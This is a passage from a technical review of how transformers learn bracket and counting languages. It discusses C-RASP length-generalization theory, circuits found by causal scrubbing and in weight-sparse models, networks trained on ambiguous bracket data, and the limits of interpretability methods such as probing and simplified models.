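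If the program also requires that opens minus closes never exceed 4, it recognizes Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of 4. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example. C-RASP can't express parity, intuitively because parity changes with every additional 1, while a comparison separates small counts from large ones. It also can't express Dyck-2 without a depth limit, or determine which of two symbols came last when other symbols may come in between.

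### How long the training strings must be

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner, which sees every string up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that gets them all right. If the task has a C-RASP program, that transformer is correct at every length once the training strings are long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how long they must be, and it doesn't cover training by gradient descent.

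Very similar programs can give the same answers even on long inputs. For example, the Dyck-1 program and a version with a maximum depth of 1,000 agree on every string of up to 2,001 symbols. A learner can choose between these two by preferring the simpler one, but a general guarantee requires knowing the input length by which any two non-equivalent programs of a given size must have disagreed.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no procedure can compute such a length for C-RASP, even for programs with just two levels of counting, like the one for Dyck-1. With such a procedure, one could find out whether a program accepts any string at all by comparing it with a program that accepts nothing, checking every string up to the computed length. But for any polynomial equation, one can write a two-level program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its various symbols solve the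 equation, and that accepts at least one string for every solution. The procedure would therefore make it possible to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which Matiyasevich had already proved no procedure can do.

With fixed precision, however, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that training strings of length exponential in the program's size are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. This result is closer to practice because real computers have fixed precision, though training on strings that long is rarely feasible. This result and the previous one both concern the hardest program of a given size. They imply only that no general formula can certify that the training strings were long enough, not that Dyck-1 needs long ones.

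### Finite-state languages that counting can handle

Parity and Dyck-1 with limited depth are both regular, but C-RASP can express only the second. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) shows that C-RASP can express exactly those regular languages whose machines can be built from machines for Dyck-1 with limited depth, by feeding the states of one machine into the next and combining the results. The paper also gives an efficient test for whether a language qualifies.

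The boundary can separate languages that look almost alike. One example language consists of strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other of strings made from ab and aabb. If each a counts as +1 and each b as −1, a string in the first language whose running total drops to −1 must continue to −2 before it can return to zero. Whenever the total is back at zero, the number of b's that brought it to −1 must therefore equal the number that brought it to −2, and a program can check this by counting.

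In the second language, the total is 1 after both "a" and "aab", but another a is legal only after "a". Both kinds of block can occur any number of times, so the program can't use the counts to distinguish the two cases. It would have to track which symbol came last, which C-RASP can't do. Yang, Veseli and colleagues found that transformers generalized very differently on the two languages.

They then tested 125 regular languages. They trained transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested whether each could output the state of the corresponding machine after every symbol in strings of up to 500. A separator followed every symbol, and the networks output states only at the separators, so they couldn't read the state directly off the current symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages in C-RASP and fell quickly for the others, usually soon after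 the strings exceeded the training length.

The experiment shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually does. For each language, the researchers picked the configuration with the best accuracy on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five that were perfect at the training lengths, and their main results show the best of those five. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing because they occurred despite the same generous search.

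### Predictions against trained transformers

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. In the length test, transformers were trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. The researchers tried 27 designs, combining three network sizes with nine ways of handling position, and ran each five times. They counted a task as solved if any run reached 90% at every size.

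C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. The runner-up correctly predicted 10, but predicting failure every time would have scored the same, because transformers failed on ten of the tasks. C-RASP was wrong about Dyck-1 with limited depth, Dyck-2 with limited depth, and a retrieval task.

For the bracket tasks, size means the number of bracket pairs, and the transformer had to predict the set of legal next symbols at every position in a string. In a separate experiment, one design, which used rotary encodings, was trained and tested on strings of the same size.

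| Language | C-RASP prediction | Same size in training and test | Trained up to 32 pairs, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | solvable | solved at every size up to 256 | failed |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | solvable | solved at every size up to 256 | failed |
| Dyck-1, unlimited depth | solvable | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by one run |
| Dyck-2, unlimited depth | not solvable | solved up to 64 pairs | failed |

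When nesting depth was limited, the transformers learned both languages but didn't generalize to much longer strings. One possible reason is that they also had to recognize when the depth had reached its limit, an extra step that was also difficult for Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers. These failures are compatible with the successes of Yang, Veseli and colleagues, who searched far more extensively for each language, since training may seldom find a solution even when one exists.

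The success on unlimited Dyck-1 is also weak support for the theory, because only one of 135 runs succeeded. That run used a medium-sized transformer with a start symbol and no position encoding, which is the design closest to the counting construction, but the other four runs of the same design failed. The result shows that training can find a solution that works at eight times the training size, but it doesn't show that training usually finds one.

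C-RASP only counts, so it leaves out attention that depends on content. The retrieval task requires such attention, because the transformer has to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report what came after it. C-RASP therefore predicts failure, but 5 of the 27 designs generalized to longer inputs. When Altabaa and colleagues forced every attention head to be uniform, as C-RASP assumes, transformers did much worse on many of the tasks.

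No C-RASP program for parity exists, which correctly predicts that transformers fail at the task but does not explain why they fail even on short strings. With strings of eight symbols, the transformers' accuracy on a large training set was still only 50% to 59%. There are only 256 such strings, and a transformer could in principle store the answer for each, so the failure at this length must come from training.

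## Two bracket-counting circuits found inside transformers

Theories such as C-RASP predict which counting tasks a transformer can learn, but not how a particular trained network counts. To find that out, researchers have to locate the circuit, the part of the network that does the computation. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety group Redwood Research tested an account of the circuit in a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI extracted a bracket-counting circuit from a transformer that predicts Python code. Both networks count by averaging, like the hand-built transformer of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

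### A bracket checker that works from the right

Redwood's transformer classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each and no mask, so every position can attend to every other. A start symbol comes before the first bracket, and the final classifier uses only the activations at that symbol. Most of the 100,000 training strings were random, with balanced ones making up about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and strings that other models had misclassified. The network classified 99.99% of the random strings correctly.

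The researchers label each head by its layer and number within that layer, starting from zero. At each position, head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones. Each opening bracket contributes a vector in one direction, and each closing bracket contributes one in almost exactly the opposite direction. The average of these vectors therefore encodes p, the share of opening brackets from that position to the end of the string.

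A balanced string has to pass two tests on p. The equal-count test requires p to be exactly 0.5 at the first bracket, where the average covers the whole string. The never-negative test requires p to be no higher than 0.5 at any position. If opening brackets outnumber closing ones between some position and the end, at least one of them never closes. The string "())(()" passes the equal-count test but fails the never-negative test at position 4:

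| Position | From here to the end | p | Never-negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 |)(() | 3/6 = 0.5 | pass |
| 2 | ))(() | 2/5 = 0.4 | pass |
| 3 | )(() | 2/4 = 0.5 | pass |
| 4 | (() | 2/3 = 0.67 | fail |
| 5 | | 1/2 = 0.5 | pass |
| 6 | ) | 0/1 = 0 | pass |

Counting from the left would work just as well. Redwood suggests that the network counts from the right because the classifier takes its answer from the start of the string.

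The small networks that follow attention in the first two layers use p to compute two yes-or-no results: the equal-count test at the first bracket and the never-negative test at every position. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the equal-count result to the start symbol. Head 2.1 collects the never-negative results from all positions. It concentrates its attention on the positions that fail, so a single failure is diluted less than in the hand-built transformer.

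Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to whether the string starts with "(". This check is logically unnecessary. If a string has equal numbers of "(" and ")" but starts with ")", the rest of it has one more "(" than ")", so the string fails the never-negative test at position 2.

Redwood doesn't say why the network learned the extra check, but there are several plausible reasons. About half of all random strings start with ")", and the network can reject them from that symbol alone. The never-negative test can also be very close. In a string with 20 brackets of each kind, p at position 2 is 20/39, or 0.513, barely above the limit. Head 0.0 also computes p most cleanly at opening brackets, where its attention doesn't depend on the kind of bracket it attends to. A closing bracket in first position may distort the average that the equal-count test needs.

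### Testing the explanation by swapping activations

This description came from inspecting the network and could still be wrong, even if it looks right. Redwood therefore developed causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by making every replacement of the network's activations that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that head 2.1's output matters only because it shows whether the string passed the never-negative test. When the network classifies "(())", the researchers can replace that output with the head's output for "()()()", because both strings pass. They replace the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with outputs from other strings that have the same equal-count result. They take any activations the hypothesis treats as irrelevant from randomly chosen strings. The network then classifies "(())" using activations from several different strings. If the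 hypothesis is right, the network's answer should stay the same.

Redwood repeated this for 2,000 samples per hypothesis and turned the average loss into a score:

score = 1 − (loss after swapping − original loss) / (loss with shuffled answers)

The original loss was 0.0003, and the loss with shuffled answers was 4.30. A loss of 0.52 after swapping therefore gives a score of 88%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
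|---|---|---|---|
| A: two heads test for equal counts, one runs the never-negative test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: A, plus the check for "(" at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: B, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 using only the first bracket and head 0.0's average there | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D: C, with a formula for how head 0.0 encodes p | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| E: B, with head 2.1 using a separate test result from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
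| F: E, with a corrected version of p | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| G: D and F together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Hypothesis A omits the check that a string starts with an opening bracket. The string "))((" has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so A lets its equal-count output replace the one for "(())". But heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to the initial ")", so the replacement pushes the model towards classifying a balanced string as unbalanced. Adding the check cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The omission could not be seen from the 88% score alone, but the researchers had found it earlier by plotting the heads' outputs for different kinds of string.

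Hypothesis E is more demanding because head 2.1 receives activations from up to 40 independently chosen strings, and a single false alarm can make the network reject a balanced string. If each swapped activation had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, 40 of them would cause at least one 55% of the time. The average loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, which fits this explanation.

Part of the problem was the definition of p. Head 0.0 gives most of its attention to later positions, but some of it goes to earlier ones. Suppose a string of ten brackets has two opening brackets among the first six and three among the last four. From position 7 onwards, p is 0.75. If the head gives 30% of its attention to the first six brackets, its average is

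0.3 × 2/6 + 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.625

This is lower than 0.75 but still above 0.5. Redwood proved that the corrected average always falls on the same side of 0.5 as p if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and attention increases with position. The two can fall on opposite sides when the numbers are unequal, but the equal-count test rejects those strings anyway. The corrected average also explains why head 2.1 often misses a final "(" in strings with many surplus closing brackets.

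### What the scores leave unexplained

The full hypothesis, G, scored 72%, which is less impressive than it sounds. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. The network's loss after the swaps for G was 1.22. A Redwood researcher acknowledged this comparison but argued that the explanation was still meaningful, because the network is very confident and so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 to the loss for that string. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was 82% after the swaps, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The hypothesis captures part of the computation, but its detailed account of the never-negative test is clearly incomplete.

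The hypothesis may omit part of what head 1.1 does. Redwood had early evidence that this head detects some violations of the never-negative condition and passes the result to the first bracket, where head 2.0 uses it. Under the hypothesis this route is irrelevant, so the experiment replaces the activations along it with activations from random strings.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation either. Redwood also tested a more specific hypothesis than E by splitting head 2.1's input at each position into four parts and drawing each part from a different string. The score should have been no higher than E's, but it rose from 77% to 84% because drawing the parts separately diluted the stray signals that caused false alarms. The researchers rejected the improvement as spurious and suggested letting an adversary choose which parts to draw together.

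The choice of test strings further limits the results. Redwood used only random strings because the network had trouble with tricky ones. Only about one in eight random strings of 40 brackets has equal numbers of each kind, so the equal-count test alone can reject most of them. Few strings in the data passed both that test and the first-bracket check but failed the never-negative test. The experiments also don't show whether the method works beyond 40 brackets.

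Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of *Causal Scrubbing*, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. He still thought the score was the most reasonable measure of an explanation, but doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models. Another researcher replied that an explanation of a toy network for modular arithmetic had done quite well on the same kind of test.

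### Closing a list in Python code

The OpenAI network had a broader task than the bracket checker. It predicted the next token, a piece of text that the model treats as one symbol, in Python code written by other language models. Gao and colleagues examined how it closed lists. After "values = [5, 3, 11", the correct continuation is "]". After "values = 5, 3, 11", it is "", which closes both lists. A single "]" could close only the inner list, but a comma would normally follow, and the model treats "]," as one token, distinct from "]".

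In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and often takes part in several unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues instead trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Most of the models had eight layers, read up to 256 tokens and had no position encoding.

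To extract a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task. A node is a single neuron or a single channel, which is one number in the lists that the network passes between its parts. They replaced the activation of each node outside the set with its average on the training data, a procedure called mean ablation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

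The circuit for closing lists has three steps.

Each "[" token activates three channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value, which is high at opening square brackets.

The averaging head has a query close to zero and the same key at every position, so its attention is uniform. It averages the bracket value over all tokens so far and writes the result to another channel. Gao and colleagues call this result the nesting depth, although it is the frequency of "[" in the text so far.

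**Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query and turns it into a choice between "]" and "]]". It relies on an attention sink, a learned number that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes nothing to the output. If each of n tokens has a score of s, the tokens' total share of the attention is

n·exp(s) / (exp(sink) + n·exp(s))

When s is well below the sink's score, almost all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs nearly nothing. When s is high enough, the tokens get nearly all the attention, and the head's output favours "]]".

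The switch can be very sharp. Suppose the score is 120 times the average and the sink's score is 12. In a text of 20 tokens, one "[" gives an average of 0.05 and a score of 6, so the tokens together receive about 5% of the attention. Two "[" tokens give an average of 0.1 and a score of 12, which raises the share to about 95%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from the trained model.

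### Two failures that the circuit predicts

The circuit averages over all the preceding text, so a "[" outside the list should count as much as one inside it. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting the comment "# Don't get distracted: [" before a flat list. The model then closed the list with "]]", although the list had only one open bracket.

The three steps also don't subtract anything for closing brackets, so an earlier list that had already closed would raise the average too, unless another part of the model corrects for it. The published test used an unmatched bracket, so it doesn't show whether closed lists have this effect.

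The other predicted failure involves long lists. Each new element adds tokens but no opening brackets, so the average falls even though the depth stays the same. Two brackets in 80 tokens average 0.025, less than one bracket in 20 tokens, which averages 0.05. With the same illustrative settings, the switch behaves as follows:

| Text | Average | Share of attention on tokens | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
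| Flat list, 20 tokens | 0.05 | 5% | ] | ] |
| Nested list, 20 tokens | 0.10 | 95% | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a stray "[", 25 tokens | 0.08 | 69% | ]] | ] |
| Nested list, 80 tokens | 0.025 | 1% | ] | ]] |

When Gao and colleagues lengthened nested lists, the full, unpruned model began to predict "]" instead of "]]". As the lists grew, the activation of the channel that holds the average fell, along with the model's probability of the correct answer. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the sparse weights don't cause it. This suggests that dense models may also average over the text, although another mechanism could produce the same error.

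These results are stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because the circuit correctly predicted specific mistakes the model would make on kinds of input that weren't used to find it.

Length affects the two networks differently partly because they use their averages for different tasks. The bracket checker only has to test whether opening and closing brackets are equally common, and the correct threshold for that is 0.5 at every length. Distinguishing one open bracket from two, however, requires a threshold that falls as the text gets longer. A threshold halfway between the two cases would be 0.075 at 20 tokens and 0.019 at 80. Dividing the average by a second average that tracks length would solve this, as in the proof that uses a start symbol, but the circuit has no such step.

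The two networks' training also differed in how much it favored exact counting. Redwood's labels followed the exact rule, and changing a single bracket in a balanced string always makes it unbalanced. The Python model was trained to predict all kinds of code, and choosing between "]" and "]]" was a tiny part of that task. If most lists were short and stray brackets were rare, the frequency of "[" would usually have given the right answer, and a more exact method would hardly have reduced the loss. Even with exact labels, though, Redwood's model still struggled with tricky strings.

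### How far to trust the extracted circuit

In its simplified form, the list-closing circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 connections, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 connections. A simpler circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Its components have only 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that they could have found the quotation-mark circuit without examples chosen for the task, but they doubted that this would work for the bracket circuit.

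Gao and colleagues also simplified the bracket circuit by hand. Attention in layer 3 amplifies the average from layer 2, so they removed the layer 3 contribution and scaled up the layer 2 one to compensate. They did something similar with the last layer, which adjusts the final output. Such rescaling can hide real computation, so they checked whether the parts they removed were redundant. Deleting the layer 3 contribution raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the contribution was mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

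*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the analysis to single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. The same weight can still play different roles in several circuits, so an explanation that fits lists may not cover everything the weight does.

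Mean ablation raises a more basic doubt. Redwood objects that the average can be a value that never occurs in normal use. If a channel is always either −1 or 1, for example, its average might be 0, and the rest of the network may respond to 0 unpredictably. Gao and colleagues reply that unusual values should damage performance far more often than they improve it, so the method should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. They also ran the reverse test, and removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance on their tasks.

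They acknowledge, however, that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires activations with the same meaning to be interchangeable. The dilution failure shows why the bracket circuit would have trouble meeting it. If the channel in layer 2 represented depth, its activation in a short nested list could replace its activation in a long one of the same depth without affecting the answer. But the activation is lower in the long list, and the model's answer changes with it. Describing the channel as representing the frequency of "[" avoids this problem.

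Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that the search for a small circuit can mislead by assembling one for a task the model never learned. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. This rule makes no sense as English, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, which predicts "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

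Other circuits did a real task, but differently from the full model. In one, an attention head spread its attention uniformly, although the same head in the full model attended strongly to a character's name. In another experiment, Drori repeated the search 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one male and one female character. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, which works only if the two characters differ in gender. When both had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

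Drori studied small models trained on simple English stories and set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. Drori did not examine the bracket circuit, which has evidence behind it that most of these circuits lack. The full model made the mistakes that the bracket circuit predicted. This strongly suggests that the model averages over the text, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the simplified diagram.

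Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. They have not been able to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They analysed only three circuits in detail, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in these small models.

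## Models that fit the same bracket data and follow different rules

Few of the random strings in Redwood's data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. If a training set contains no such strings, a network can get every training string right either by comparing the two totals or by checking the nesting.

| String | Equal totals | Correctly nested | Do the two rules agree? |
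|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes, both accept |
| (())) | no | no | yes, both reject |
|)( | yes | no | no |

The missing strings are common. Ten opening and ten closing brackets can form 184,756 different strings, of which only 16,796 are balanced. The two rules disagree about the other 167,960. More training data of the same kind would never show which rule is intended.

### What 270 transformers learned from ambiguous data

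In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on data of this kind. The training set had 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half of them balanced and half with unequal totals. The test set had 1,000 strings with equal totals but incorrect nesting. A network that checks nesting rejects all of these test strings, while one that only compares totals accepts them.

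The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. They trained each combination of settings 15 times, with different starting weights and orders of the training strings. Every network classified at least 99% of ordinary held-out strings correctly, but their answers on the test strings varied widely.

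| Layers | Networks | Accepted all test strings | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Only three networks rejected every test string. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical. That description fits the one-layer networks well, but most of the deeper networks fall between the two rules. The one-layer networks failed to learn nesting. This is consistent with the transformer that Bhattamishra and colleagues built by hand, which needs a second layer to check whether the depth ever fell below zero.

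Eighteen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, accepted a test string if it started with "(" and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it gets about half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up comparing totals had the same test score earlier in training.

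Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to compare totals, but made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting, so it doesn't consistently favour one rule as the simpler one. The number of heads had no measurable effect. Changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the training strings could move the test score by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs trained on the same data all rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none of them simply compared totals, though they also had more weights than the transformers.

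### Changing the rule without a string that separates them

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task to ask whether the mix of unambiguous strings influences which rule a network learns. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when more small changes to a network's weights leave its loss almost unchanged. In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions have the same loss on n examples, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to one. Gradient descent doesn't choose solutions by Bayesian probability, so it was unclear whether the theory would predict which solution training finds.

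Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training string more weight would change λ for networks that followed each rule. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are balanced except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other and spend more steps below depth zero than above it. Wang and Murfet generated more of each kind and trained 100 three-layer networks on each mixture.

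| Training data | Example of an added string | Test strings rejected, average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | (()))) | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | ))(((( | 49.7% |

Both rules reject all the added strings, so the new data fit both. Even so, the "almost nested" strings led all 100 networks to compare totals, plausibly because the depth in such a string is negative only at the last two positions, and a network that checks for negative depth can detect it at only those positions. In "))((((", by contrast, the depth is negative at half of the positions.

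The theory predicted the direction of both changes but explained only one. The "almost nested" strings raised λ for networks that checked nesting, as intended. The "almost equal" strings should have raised λ for networks that compared totals, but λ fell for both kinds of network, and fell more for those that checked nesting.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues also tried to predict a network's behaviour on the test strings by examining it only on ordinary ones. The networks gave their answer at an end marker, so the researchers looked at how that marker's attention was spread over the string. Some heads separated the positions where the depth was below zero from the others. In "()))((", for example, such a head might give high weights to the third, fourth and fifth symbols and low weights to the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it made this separation in at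 least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

Of the two-layer and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. Li and colleagues compared several predictors on networks held out from the analysis to see how much the heads add to what a researcher would already know. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

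| Predictor | Familiar training settings | New combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Attention helped predict how networks with new settings would turn out. For familiar settings, looking up how similar networks had turned out worked better than looking inside the network. The five general statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't involve depth, but they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on understanding what the heads do.

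The heads also played different roles. Some, which Li and colleagues called violation-detecting, always favoured positions below depth zero. Sign-matching heads were far more common. They favoured positions below zero only if the string also ended below zero, and otherwise favoured the remaining positions. Both types were associated with the nesting rule. When the researchers replaced all attention with uniform attention, networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer test strings, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so these heads had been hindering the nesting rule even though their presence predicted it. This makes sense because every test string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head favours the positions that don't violate the rule.

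This result holds when Li and colleagues sort the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on ordinary strings instead, uniform attention tended to lower the test score for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favoured the faults on test strings. Uniform attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so testing only on familiar data would have made the attention patterns seem to hardly matter.

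### Many attention patterns for the same task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* explains why attention patterns can be misleading. "Myopic" here means examining one component of a network without the rest. The study considers two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket when nesting depth is limited. It assumes that the first layer has labelled every bracket with its type and depth, and proves that such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of each matched pair cancel in the second layer.

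Suppose a string starts with "[" followed by many copies of "()". The next closing bracket must be "]", however many pairs there are. If each pair left a small residue r, a thousand pairs would leave 1,000r. Layer normalization would then shrink the trace of the "[" to almost nothing, and the network could no longer identify which bracket was open.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention. An opening bracket can contribute one vector and its matching closing bracket the exact opposite, so matched pairs cancel and the sum contains one vector for each bracket still open, labelled with its depth. The small network after attention then picks out the deepest one. The sum holds all the information a stack would, although the attention pattern doesn't look like a stack.

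Training also produced varied attention patterns. The study trained transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The study compared the second-layer attention patterns of 40 networks on the same string, using the sum of squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Unlike the patterns in Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks, most did not concentrate on the latest open bracket. When the study fixed the first layer's output to a separate label for each combination of type and depth, the average difference dropped to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore probably comes from differences in the first layer's output.

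Measuring whether matched brackets cancel is more useful than measuring the attention pattern. Among networks with a fixed first layer, those in which matched pairs cancelled poorly were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. Both cancellation and accuracy improved when training included a penalty for any change in output caused by adding a balanced block to the front of a string.

The study also proves that two networks can have the same weight matrix and still compute different functions. The proof relies on deleting weights from a large random network, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained ones. It also isn't an argument against tracing a whole circuit, as Redwood and OpenAI did.

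### Simplified copies that fail on new strings

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The second layer appeared to find the latest open bracket by matching depths, much as in Yao and colleagues' construction. Friedman and colleagues then simplified that layer's queries and keys, each a list of 32 numbers.

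With only four directions left, the copy almost always made the same predictions as the original on strings with a familiar arrangement of opening and closing brackets. On new arrangements, the copy often disagreed with the original, which stayed nearly perfect. This happened on strings shorter than 32 symbols as well as on longer ones, so length, which can separately cause transformers to fail, was not the only cause.

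On strings nested deeper than any in training, the original network was correct about 75% of the time. A copy with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The strongest directions captured a depth's parity better than its exact value, so the copies often attended to a bracket whose depth was off by two. Anyone who studied only the copy would have expected the original to fail on strings that it handled correctly.

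Another simplified copy of the network gave all its attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. For example, if the original gives 40% of its attention to the right bracket and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, the copy gives the right bracket 100% and removes the interference from the others. Judging the network by this copy would have made it look more reliable than it was.

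Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in transformers trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords.

### A readable depth, a set of counters or a stack

Probing avoids some of these problems because it tests only whether a simple classifier, the probe, can read a quantity such as depth from a network's activations. To check that the probe hasn't merely memorized its training data, a researcher trains a second probe on shuffled answers and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference is called selectivity. Singh's selectivities for transformers trained on Dyck-1 and shuffled languages range from 49 percentage points for Dyck-1 to 86 for one bracket type in a shuffle of six. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*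 also tried its probes on a transformer whose weights came from a compiled RASP program for Dyck-1, and they detected the depth too.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the depth, but only an intervention can test whether the network uses it. Singh took the main direction w from the probe's weights and subtracted from each final activation h the part that lay along it:

new h = h − (w·h)w

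This change left almost no strings with every prediction correct. Accuracy at individual positions fell much less, so the strict scoring exaggerates the damage.

There is also reason to expect this result whatever the network stores, because the output layer only has to compute whether each depth is above zero. A direction that helps a probe read the depth is likely to help with this too, so removing it could ruin the predictions even if the network stored only whether each type of bracket had a depth above zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns more generally that changing activations along one direction can separate quantities that normally change together, so an effect on the output may not reveal how the network usually works.

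The results suggest that each bracket type's depth can be read from the network, and that the output probably depends on those depths. They are not evidence of a stack, because a network that represented only the depths would make no errors on these languages, and the probes tested only for depths. Even "a set of counters" is a loose description, because a transformer keeps no running count.

A better test for a stack uses a language in which order matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. When the networks had to predict a closing bracket, at least 98% of the second layer's attention went to the latest open bracket. The researchers then blocked single connections or removed directions their probes had found, and measured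 accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the latest open bracket | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 |
| Remove the directions that encode depth | about 0 |

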